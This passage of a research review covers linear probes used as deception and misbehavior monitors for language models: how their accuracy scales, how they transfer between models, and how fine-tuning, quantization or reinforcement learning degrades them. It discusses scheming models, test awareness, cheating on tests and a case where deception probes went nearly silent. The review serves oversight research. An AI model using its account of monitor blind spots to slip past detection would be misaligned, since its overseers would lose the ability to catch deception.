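| Sycophancy | 25% | 3,000 | 780 |
| Truth | 14% | not reached | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | 13% | not reached | 20,000 |
| Prompt injection | 12% | 8,200 | 1,300 |
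| Policy violation | 11% | 220,000 | 88,000 |

The square root comes from fitting curves to the data, not from a theory. The pattern is a little surprising, because a probe with more weights normally needs more examples, and the all-layer probe has 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 on the largest. One possible explanation is that the difference between true and false statements accounts for more of the variation in a larger model's activations. A probe could then find it from a few examples despite the extra dimensions.

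The last-token probe has far fewer weights than the all-layer probe and does better when labels are scarce. When both were trained to detect truth, the all-layer probe first overtook it at 10,000 labels in the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 in the smaller ones. With a million labels, the all-layer probe led by 0.08 AUROC at 0.5B but by less than 0.005 at 32B and 72B. So in the largest models, a single layer at a single token contains nearly all the information the all-layer probe could extract.

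### Estimating a larger model from smaller ones

The laws can be fitted in advance, which is useful for anyone studying weak models to learn about strong ones. Wu and Wei fitted them on the smaller models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. With the most labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the actual error in 72% of cases.

That margin is less impressive when the error itself is only 0.06, so they also counted how often a prediction was within 25% of the measured error. The law's predictions were that close in 72% of cases too, compared with 49% when assuming that the next model would be no better than the last. Predicting the error at every number of labels was harder, and 47% of those predictions were within 0.02.

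The size law was also tested over a wider range, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or less to predict results for those with 32 and 72 billion. Of these 22 predictions, 68% were within 0.02 of the measured result, compared with 23% when assuming no improvement. A developer can therefore roughly estimate how well a new probe will work on a model ten or twenty times larger, provided the task and model family are the same.

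### Readability also grows during training

Other factors besides size also make a model easier for probes to read. Wu and Wei also tested OLMo-3, for which the Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. They trained a new last-token probe on each checkpoint, again with up to a million truth labels.

In the 7B model, the probe error was 0.286 after 10,000 of about 1.4 million steps in the first stage of pretraining. It fell to 0.151 by the end of that stage and 0.105 by the end of the second, and was 0.111 in the released base model. In the 32B model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of the first stage and 0.072 at release. Early in training, the 32B model had a higher probe error than the released 7B model, despite having more than four times as many parameters.

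Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, lowered the error again. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.096 in the 7B model and from 0.072 to 0.062 in the 32B model. Nearly all of this improvement was present after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and later stages changed the error by no more than 0.002. With only 1,000 labels, the 7B model's error fell by more, from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16.

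Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. At 100,000 labels, the assistant versions' error was 60 to 87% of the base models' error at every size. Two newer assistant models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, did not clearly improve, with errors about 0.005 above what the law for Qwen3.5 base models gives at that size.

Some of the gain may come from where the probe reads. It reads the prompt's last token, which is part of the chat format and comes just before the assistant's reply. Post-training makes it more useful for a model to gather the information for its answer at that token, while a base model may leave the information elsewhere. The probe would then improve even if the model represented truth no more clearly overall.

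### Whether one representation sharpens or a new one appears

None of these results shows an obvious jump. A probe on the 7B OLMo-3 model was already well above chance before 1% of the first training stage was complete, and the errors of the seven Qwen2.5 models follow an unbroken line. The representations of true and false statements seem to move apart gradually.

The same decline could also happen without any sharpening. Larger models know more facts, and Wu and Wei deliberately included obscure people and places in the truth dataset. Suppose a probe perfectly sorts the statements whose truth a model knows, and gives every other statement the same middling score. It can then fail only when it compares two unknown statements, and it gets half of those comparisons right by chance. If the model knows a share k of the statements, the error is:

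(1 − k)² / 2

An error of 0.18 corresponds to a model that has learned the truth values of 40% of the statements, and an error of 0.056 to one that has learned 67%. On this account, the smallest model could represent truth as clearly as the largest but have learned fewer of the truth values.

The sycophancy results are somewhat at odds with this explanation. Wu and Wei kept only facts for which the assistant version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. The larger models presumably knew these facts too, yet the error still fell with size, and faster than on the truth dataset. But the filter was weak, because a model answering yes or no at random could pass as many as one pair of statements in four. About one pair in eight passed, so the smallest model may have guessed correctly on some of them.

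Other results suggest that small and large models store truth in similar ways. The best layer for the last-token probe was between 64 and 80% of the way through the network in every Qwen2.5 model. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made almost no difference on average across 13 base models. If small models stored truth nonlinearly and larger ones stored it linearly, the neural network should have outperformed the linear probe on the small models.

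These results don't show that the representation stays the same, because Wu and Wei trained a new probe at every size and checkpoint, and each probe could have used a different direction. The error of newly trained probes might still fall smoothly even if one representation of truth gradually replaced another.

### A sharper change for deceptive arguments

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a threshold in *Caught in the Act*. They had models argue for either a right or a wrong answer to multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as business ethics and nutrition. A linear probe then tried to distinguish the two kinds of argument using the activations at the last token. The models were four Qwen2.5 assistants with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained to work through problems in writing before answering.

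The probes' accuracy was at chance for the 1.5B models, 70 to 80% for the 7B and 14B assistants, and above 90% for the 7B reasoning model. The reasoning model is the same size as one of the assistants, so its higher accuracy must come from something other than size, such as its extra training or the kind of arguments it wrote. It is the only reasoning model of that size in the study.

Boxo and colleagues' results may exaggerate how suddenly the signal appears as models get larger, because the small models were also worse at producing the behavior. Of the 1.5B assistant's responses, 66.5% counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. The researchers filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, but a model that is bad at arguing for a wrong answer may still have little deception to represent.

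The number of training labels could also affect what a probe finds. On Wu and Wei's truth task, the last-token probe needed 395 labels to get halfway to its floor on the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, but only 99 on the 7B model. With a small training set, a gradual difference between models can therefore look like a signal that is absent from one and present in the other.

### Many directions instead of one

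Boxo and colleagues also used iterative nullspace projection to count the directions that carried the signal. They trained a linear probe, removed its direction from every activation, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in the 3B model and nearly 100 in both the 14B assistant and the 7B reasoning model.

A hundred directions may represent fewer than a hundred kinds of deception, because many could carry the same information or cues that accompany a weak argument, such as its tone. If a probe estimates a direction slightly wrong, removing that direction leaves part of the signal for the next probe to find. Larger models also have more room for redundant directions, since each activation contains 2,048 numbers in the 3B model and 5,120 in the 14B model.

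Even simple redundancy affects whether a signal persists. An update to the model could disturb the combination of directions that a frozen probe uses but leave enough of the signal for a refit probe to read. Erasing a single direction may also change nothing, because dozens of others still carry the signal.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) also found that one dimension was not enough. On Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, probes using a single dimension had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five or more dimensions recovered the signal.

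Kumar's results also show that an apparent effect of model size can come from the probes' training data. Ordinary probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but did much worse when the style of the text changed, and the problem seemed to grow in larger models. Training the probes on more varied styles raised the average AUROC on new styles to about 0.98 and worked at both 4 and 27 billion parameters, so Kumar attributes the apparent decline to narrow training data.

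### What these results leave open for lying

The labels in Wu and Wei's datasets describe the text rather than the model's behavior. The base models only read statements, some of them false, and nobody asked them to lie. The researchers wrote every sycophantic reply in advance. In the jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets, each example ends with the same refusal, so the label shows whether the request was harmful, not whether the model would have complied.

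The laws are still relevant to the argument that a liar has to keep track of the truth, because they suggest that stronger models distinguish true statements from false ones better, which gives a lie detector a clearer signal. But a model can recognize a false statement without intending to deceive anyone, and Ghosh's persona experiments suggest that a clear signal may have little influence on what the model says.

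Boxo and colleagues used text that the models wrote themselves, but the models were following instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that this setup may not capture real deception, because their prompts shaped the models' behavior so heavily.

Studies of more realistic deception also tend to find that detection improves with model size. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors of prompted lies improved with capability across 31 models, and *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports better detection of sabotage in larger models. FAR.AI built the simulated agent tasks in *SynthDeception* partly to test the *Telling FIBS* probes on models of different sizes. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that size also helps when a lie detector guides training.

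Wu and Wei's laws also don't show that a probe trained on a small model would work on a large one. Each activation has 896 numbers in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 8,192 in the largest, so a probe trained on the smallest has too few weights to score the largest model's activations. Using it on the largest model would require a way to translate between the two models' activations.

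## Whether a probe built on one model works on another

A probe can fail on another model even when the two models' activations are equally long, because nothing in training makes the same position in the activations mean the same thing in both. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and equally long activations. The copied probes performed at chance.

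A possible reason comes from *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), which finds in experiments that independently trained copies of small transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation. Suppose model A has honest replies at (0, 0) and bad ones at (2, 0), as in the earlier example, and model B has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, with bad replies at (0, 2). A's probe direction, (1, 0), gives honest and bad replies in model B the same score. Rotating the probe direction by the same 90 degrees gives (0, 1), which separates the replies in B as well as the original direction did in A.

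### Whether models share a geometry

A rotation leaves all distances and angles between points unchanged, so it can align two models only if they arrange the same texts in roughly the same shape. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models increasingly do, and that networks trained on different data converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they improve. The paper describes each model by its kernel, a table of the inner products between its activations for every pair of inputs. If two models had identical kernels, a rotation could map one model's activations exactly onto the other's.

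Their main measure was looser and counted how many of an input's nearest neighbors two models share. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones shared more neighbors with one another. When language models were given captions and vision models were given the matching pictures, better language models also shared more neighbors with the vision models.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity scores rise simply because larger models have longer activation vectors and more layers to search for a match. They estimated this effect by shuffling which inputs were paired, then corrected for it. The correction lowered the correlation between the language model's capability and a similarity score based on the best-fitting rotation from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for a score based on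 shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that correcting for the search over layers can itself remove the trend, so whether the overall geometry converges remains an open question.

Even if language models don't become more similar as they become more capable, two of them could still be similar enough for the same probe to work on both. The direct test is to build a probe on one model and see whether it works on the other.

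### Fitting a rotation between two models

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran this test on six models: two Qwen models, two Gemma 4 models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They moved probes from each model to each of the others, giving 30 ordered pairs. Only the source model, on which the probe was trained, needs labeled examples.

They first run the same 600 sentences of neutral, unlabeled text from a reading-comprehension dataset through both models. For each sentence, they record the activation at the last token, at a layer 60% of the way through the network. This gives activations a₁, …, a₆₀₀ for the source model and b₁, …, b₆₀₀ for the target. They then subtract each model's average activation to center both sets on zero.

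They then look for the rotation R that brings the source points as close as possible to the target points:

minimize ‖Ra₁ − b₁‖² + … + ‖Ra₆₀₀ − b₆₀₀‖²

R may rotate or mirror the points but not stretch them. Finding the best-fitting R under this constraint is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Summing the products bᵢaᵢᵀ gives a matrix M. M has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ only rotate or mirror and S only stretches. Removing S gives the solution, R = UVᵀ.

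The last step is to rotate the probe and apply it to the target model's activations:

score = (R·w) · (h − m)

Here w is the source probe's direction, h is an activation in the target model, and m is the target model's average activation over the 600 sentences. R·w can be computed in advance, so the transferred probe takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

After centering, the activations for 600 sentences span at most 599 dimensions, while each activation in these models has between 2,560 and 4,096 numbers. R preserves lengths and angles within that span and discards any part of the probe outside it. R can therefore also connect models whose activations differ in length.

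### Properties of the prompt

Alpman and Altun measure success by the share of above-chance AUROC that a probe keeps:

(transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (AUROC of a probe trained on the target − 0.5)

The table shows their results for mean-difference probes, which use the average of one class minus the average of the other. It covers the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models, the only ones they tested on sycophancy. The figures are medians over the pairs, except in the sycophancy row, which uses averages.

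| What the probe detects | AUROC when trained on the target | AUROC when transferred | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| Unsafe prompts among safe lookalikes | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
| Hard math problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| True answers to questions | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |
| Sycophancy | 0.781 | 0.707 | 74% |

The probes in the first three rows detect properties of the prompt, and they lost very little performance on another model. On the other 18 pairs, which involve Llama or OLMo, they kept 94 to 99% of it. The truth probe, which is the closest in the table to a lie detector, lost more, even though truth is also a property of the text.

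The transferred probes were also usable at a fixed threshold. With false alarms held near 5%, the transferred probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for a probe trained on the target model. But the threshold has to be set on harmless prompts similar to those the probe is tested on. When Alpman and Altun set it on a different dataset, the false-alarm rate rose to 31%. Transfer was not the main cause, since the rate for probes trained on the target model also rose, to 27%.

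### Why a closer fit made transfer worse

More flexible maps match the two models' activations better than a rotation does. Alpman and Altun tried ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalizes large weights, and several nonlinear maps, including neural networks. With 20,000 sentences, these explained 58 to 66% of the variation in held-out activations, while a rotation with one overall scale factor explained 41%. But the rotation gave the best transfer at every number of sentences tested. At 20,000, its average AUROC on the first four tasks in the table was 0.891, compared with 0.871 for ridge regression.

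The explanation lies in what the fit rewards. About 97% of the variation in neutral sentences falls along a quarter of the directions. A flexible map can reduce its error by getting those directions right and shrinking the faint ones toward zero. Ridge regression multiplies each direction by

s² / (s² + λ)

where s² is the amount of variation along it and λ is the penalty. If λ is 1, a direction with a variation of 9 keeps 90% of its size, and one with a variation of 0.1 keeps only 9%. But probes need some of the faint directions. About 20% of the truth probe's squared weight, and 40% of the math probe's, was outside the top quarter. A rotation can't shrink one direction more than another, so it leaves that part of the probe intact.

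The type of probe also affects how well it transfers. Logistic regression can put a lot of weight on faint directions that help on the source model, and Alpman and Altun found that these directions match worst between models. On unsafe prompts, logistic probes transferred with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.97 for mean-difference probes. In one test with a third kind of probe, more training data raised the AUROC for detecting truth from 0.83 to 0.89 on the model the probe was trained on, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.62 on other models. Tuning a detector on a weak model can therefore make it worse on a stronger one.

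The neutral sentences are less useful for transferring misbehavior probes, because an intention to deceive probably varies very little across 600 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. The fit therefore has little data for matching that signal between models. When Alpman and Altun used more relevant text, unlabeled question-and-answer pairs in the same format as the truth test, the transferred truth probe's AUROC rose by about 0.05. Researchers could easily add text about deception in the same way, but they can't add activations from two models that are both known to be scheming.

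### Properties of the model's behavior

In the sycophancy test, a user expresses a view about a claim, and the label records whether the model changes its answer to match. Two models can therefore have different labels for the same prompt. The probe reads the end of the prompt, before the model answers, so it predicts whether the model will change its answer. When the probes were moved to another model, scores fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-difference probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes.

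Part of the loss could arise because the models give in on different prompts, and part because the direction fails to carry over. To separate these, Alpman and Altun compared three AUROCs:

1. the source probe on the source model, scored against the source model's behavior;
2. the same probe scores, scored against the target model's behavior;
3. the transferred probe on the target model, scored against the target model's behavior.

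The drop from the first to the second measures disagreement between the models, and the drop from the second to the third measures the loss of the direction. Each model is the source as often as it is the target, so on average the two drops add up to the total loss.

For mean-difference probes, the three values were 0.781, 0.758 and 0.707, so disagreement accounted for 31% of the loss and the direction for 69%. For logistic probes, disagreement accounted for 64% and the direction for 36%. These shares are imprecise because the test used only four models and 32 claims.

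The results were different on prompts where the user's view contradicted the models' own answers, the only prompts where a model can give in. On these, the mean-difference values were 0.913, 0.800 and 0.798. Disagreement explained 98% of the loss, and the direction transferred almost perfectly. Logistic probes did much worse, ending at 0.527, and the two causes contributed about equally to their loss.

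The middle value, 0.800, suggests that much of the mean-difference probe's signal reflects how strongly a prompt pushes models in general to give in. The source model's activations don't depend on the target model, so the probe could predict the target's behavior only from features of the prompt that affect both models. A probe trained on the target itself reached 0.913, so the target's activations also held information about its own choice that the transferred probe missed.

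If a weak model cheats whenever a test is easy to cheat on, a probe trained on it may learn to recognize those tests rather than the cheating. On a stronger model, the probe could then raise false alarms when the model takes such a test honestly, and miss cheating that only the stronger model would attempt. Both errors would seriously limit its use as a misbehavior detector.

### Behavior probes that did transfer

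Some probes for behavior transfer better. Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed examples (anchors) instead of fitting a rotation. This gives a list with one number per anchor in every model, so a probe trained on one model's lists can score another's. Their transferred probes kept 99% of the above-chance AUROC for predicting which multiple-choice answer a model would select, 88% for predicting whether a math solution would be correct, and 85% for detecting unsafe replies.

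So a probe can sometimes transfer even when its labels depend on the model's behavior. The unsafe-reply result is weaker evidence of this, because the probe reads the reply itself and may be detecting harmful text rather than anything about the decision to write it. The math result is harder to explain that way, but transfer clearly failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The probe trained on other models scored 0.52 there, near chance, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79, so the information was present in a form that the transferred probe could not detect.

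Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, had less success transferring probes between 16 language models. Probes for whether a model would answer correctly were right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The models' activations were much more alike in the layers before a decision became readable than in the layers after it, averaging 0.875 and 0.274 on a standard similarity score with a maximum of 1. The absolute values are hard to interpret because untrained networks scored higher than trained ones, but the gap fits the sycophancy results. Models may process a prompt in similar ways and then act on it differently.

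The most direct test on lying itself is in Nyoma's *Rift* (2026), which used the anchor method to move a deception probe between families of small models. It reports an average AUROC of 0.933, or 0.821 when the way of eliciting the lie changed along with the model. The tests were small, most using a few dozen facts or fewer, and the models were instructed to lie. Nyoma also warns that related probes may have learned to recognize the role-play prompt.

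### From weak models to strong ones

Alpman and Altun recommend training a new probe on the target model when labeled examples exist, because this takes few resources and usually works better than transferring a probe from another model. In their tests, a transferred probe did about as well as one trained on between 4 and 57 labeled examples from the target, depending on the task. Scheming has no confirmed examples to label, so even a detector that only matched one trained on a handful of examples would be valuable.

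The models in their study have between about 4 and 12 billion parameters, so it doesn't test the step from a weak model to a frontier one. Bakker and Louizos tested transfer across a larger gap, from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, using multiple-choice exam questions. The transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the large model, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on that model. A probe trained and tested on the small model reached only 0.682. A direction found in a weak model can thus work better on a stronger related model than on the weak model itself. However, both models came from the same family, and the task didn't involve deception.

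## What further training does to a fixed probe

After fitting a probe to a model, developers usually compress the model to make it cheaper to run, fine-tune it for a new use, or replace it with the next release. This section covers updates that don't reward the model for evading the probe, so any loss of probe accuracy is a side effect.

Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* is a broad test of such side effects. Duan trained linear probes on two assistants, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the probes fixed while updating the models in twelve ways. Three kinds of probe, or monitor, detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information. A fourth, called refusal-compliance, separated unsafe prompts from safe ones that merely sound unsafe, such as a question about killing a Python process. Every probe read the last token of the prompt. Duan trained five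 probes of each kind at each of six layers, using different samples of the training data. The study had 2,520 test cells, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The other seven used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Duan trained adapters for general instructions, safety refusals and removing personal information, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the model. In the seventh LoRA update, QLoRA, Duan trained a safety adapter on an already quantized model.

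Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and a probe that ended below 0.70 as unusable:

| Update | Test cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
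| Separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs and seems to leave its activations nearly unchanged too, but fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage came from the new weights, not from how the model was run.

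The number of cells makes the evidence look broader than it is. The five probes at each layer shared most of their training data, and the merged adapters nearly duplicated the separate ones. Duan tested only two models, and much of the damage occurred in the same combinations of monitor and layer regardless of the adapter.

Big drops were much more common for some monitors than for others. They occurred in 57.1% of cells for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. These rates include quantized models, which accounted for only 16 of the 768 big drops. For fine-tuned models alone, the rate must have been higher, between 82 and 86% for personal information and between 8 and 12% for refusal-compliance.

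Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property that may lie along faint directions, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also directly changed how the model handled personal information. But the refusal-compliance probe stayed comparatively stable under the safety adapters, which retrained refusals, so what the training targets doesn't reliably predict which probe will fail.

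All four monitors classify prompts, but a lie detector usually has to read the model's responses. Duan checked 12 cells with probes that read the response and found that they lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. The sample is small, but it suggests the main results may understate the problem for lie detection.

### Evidence that the signal moved

Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells to find out whether fine-tuning had erased the signal or only moved it. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC.

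Duan then tried to repair the old probes without any labels. The method runs the same unlabeled prompts through the original and updated models and fits a map A from the new activations to the old ones. The unchanged probe then scores a mapped activation:

w·(Ah) + b

In the earlier two-dimensional example, A would send the bad replies from (0.5, 2) back to (2, 0). The score can also be written as

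(Aᵀw)·h + b

which is an ordinary linear probe on the updated model, with Aᵀw as its direction. If the repaired probe works, the updated activations must still contain the property in a form that a linear probe can read.

Duan tested this repair on 216 cells, and realignment repaired all 111 that needed it. The standard for success was low, since a probe only had to regain half its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. One that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 could pass at 0.71. The actual recoveries were much larger. The personal-information probes had dropped by 0.13 to 0.15 from an original 0.855, and the best repairs brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Harmfulness probes also returned to their original level. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

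### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

Shire and Kim applied Duan's AUROC criteria to their 18 comparisons between public models, and the criteria flagged none of them. Yet with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on harmless prompts, that rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value in another.

A modest shift in scores can do this. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. Shire and Kim's worst case, the update from the Mistral-7B base model to its first assistant version, was roughly this size. After that update, the probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%,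 because their scores had risen too.

The opposite failure, in which the probe misses more harmful prompts, is more dangerous for a misbehavior monitor. Between the first and second versions of the Mistral-7B assistant, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUROC barely moved, from 0.978 to 0.973. This was the only comparison of the 18 in which the probe became much more permissive, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

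Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model on different datasets. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same number of steps on general instructions. Longer training did not make the damage worse. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side that the probe classifies as harmful. If so, safety training could be especially disruptive to a model's monitors.

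Shire and Kim easily corrected the false-positive rate by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting a new threshold from their scores. This brought the rate to within 2% of its target on average in each of the nine comparisons where they tested it. However, the new threshold did not always restore detection. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, slightly less than the original 40%.

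Realigning the activations was a less reliable fix. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with a flexible linear map, and in 13 with a rotation. This doesn't contradict Duan's result, because Duan scored repairs by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A developer who realigns a probe still has to check its threshold.

### Which stage of training moves the direction

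Shire and Kim describe two anonymous conference submissions that track probes as a base model is trained into an assistant. *Fighting the Drift* tested frozen probes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between frozen and refit probes appeared after the supervised stage. Realignment without labels closed much of the gap, but it sometimes leveled off below the refit probe or did worse than no repair. In *The Base Case*, which tested OLMo-3 7B and Apertus-8B, updates to an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model.

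The directions themselves change in a similar way. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether a model represents that it is being tested, which a scheming model would need to know. They wrote 16 pairs of short prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in activations between the two as the direction. They did this for four versions of OLMo-3: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training.

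The base model's direction was about 44 degrees from the later ones in the 7B model (cosine similarity 0.72) and about 34 degrees in the 32B model (0.83). The three later directions were less than 4 degrees from one another (cosine similarity at least 0.998). The AUROC for separating real conversations from test questions rose after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same.

Heidari and colleagues computed a new direction for each version, so these results don't directly show how a frozen probe would do. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose the two kinds of prompt form round clouds of equal size whose centers are d standard deviations apart. The AUROC of a probe along the line between the centers is then

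Φ(d/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If an update turns that line by an angle θ, the old probe retains a separation of d·cos θ. A refit AUROC of 0.90 would become 0.82 for a frozen probe at a cosine of 0.72, and 0.86 at a cosine of 0.83. At 0.998 it would still be 0.90.

Real probes can do better than this. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own assistant, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on text from its larger R1 model. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on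 prompts from other sources.

For the reasoning models, the simple formula predicted that a frozen probe would retain 82 to 86% of the separation, but the probes retained 88 to 98%. A likely reason is that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and found that they turned by similar amounts. The angle was therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still worked.

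The thresholds were again less stable. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the reasoning models.

It isn't clear why Tsatsos's probes held up so much better than most of Duan's. Tsatsos used the best layer for each model, whereas Duan's figures include weaker layers. Tsatsos also trained on XSTest, the same prompts Duan used for the refusal-compliance probe, which was the most stable of the four. But the choice of prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest, and their standard probes lost an average of 5 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on a few hundred refusals.

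Supervised fine-tuning sometimes does more than adjust what the base model has. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) found that chat training strengthened an existing refusal direction in two models but added different mechanisms in LLaMA 1 7B. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* that features found in a base model remain relevant after fine-tuning but become active in different contexts. A probe could then fail even if the feature's direction had hardly moved, because the feature would no longer indicate the same thing.

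### Whether reinforcement learning is safer for probes

Several results suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Tsatsos excluded models trained only with reinforcement learning because their activations were nearly identical to the base model's, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 on the same prompts. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that, across four models, reinforcement learning changed safety-related behavior much less than supervised fine-tuning did. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the accuracy of newly trained probes on OLMo-2 7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning and then leveled off.

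One exception is the coding run in the same work, where a frozen probe lost accuracy. A more worrying exception is a run in FAR.AI's *Obfuscation Atlas*, in which researchers trained a model on a coding task by reinforcement learning, with no penalty from a detector. According to the blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) in *The Probe Went Silent*, the AUROC of deception probes trained on data from outside the task fell from 0.991 to 0.376.

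An AUROC this far below 0.5 looks more like the inversions EleutherAI found when it moved probes between datasets than like a faded signal. Training may instead have changed what the model represents as true, so that it no longer represented some of its false statements as false. Refitting a probe would not show which explanation is right, because the new probe could learn some other difference between the two groups.

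### A stable representation that the model uses differently

Training can also change a model's behavior without disturbing the information a probe reads. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and trained probes to make the same judgment from the models' activations.

The study measures sensitivity as the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. Zero is chance level, and a negative value means that the scores are in the wrong order. On newspaper texts, the probes had a median sensitivity of 2.66. The models' answers had much lower sensitivity. On the same prompts, post-training lowered the sensitivity of Qwen3 8B's answers from −0.36 to −1.01. Across the three sets of texts, post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers in 14 of 18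 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 across model families.

Post-training helped on a different question, whether a statement containing a negation was true. Probes could detect the answer almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use that information in their answers until they were post-trained.

To find where the change occurred, Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into another. From the middle layers onward, copying the states at the question that followed a text transferred the change in the answers, but copying the states at the text did not. A probe on the text could therefore stay accurate after an update that changes what the model says about the text. A probe on the question or the answer is closer to where the change happens, but may be more likely to need refitting.

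In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on short chat messages. Probe results on the texts changed little. So a small amount of honest training data can reverse a model's answers in another setting, while probes can still read the information behind them.

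Human or AI authorship is very different from misconduct, and classifiers using only word counts did about as well as the probes. The result is still a warning about truth probes, because a stable AUROC after an update shows only that the model can still distinguish true statements from false ones, not that its answers follow that distinction. Heidari and colleagues found something similar for test awareness. Adding their direction to the activations had a stronger effect on the model's statements about being tested at each later training stage, even though the direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning.

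### Repair without examples of scheming

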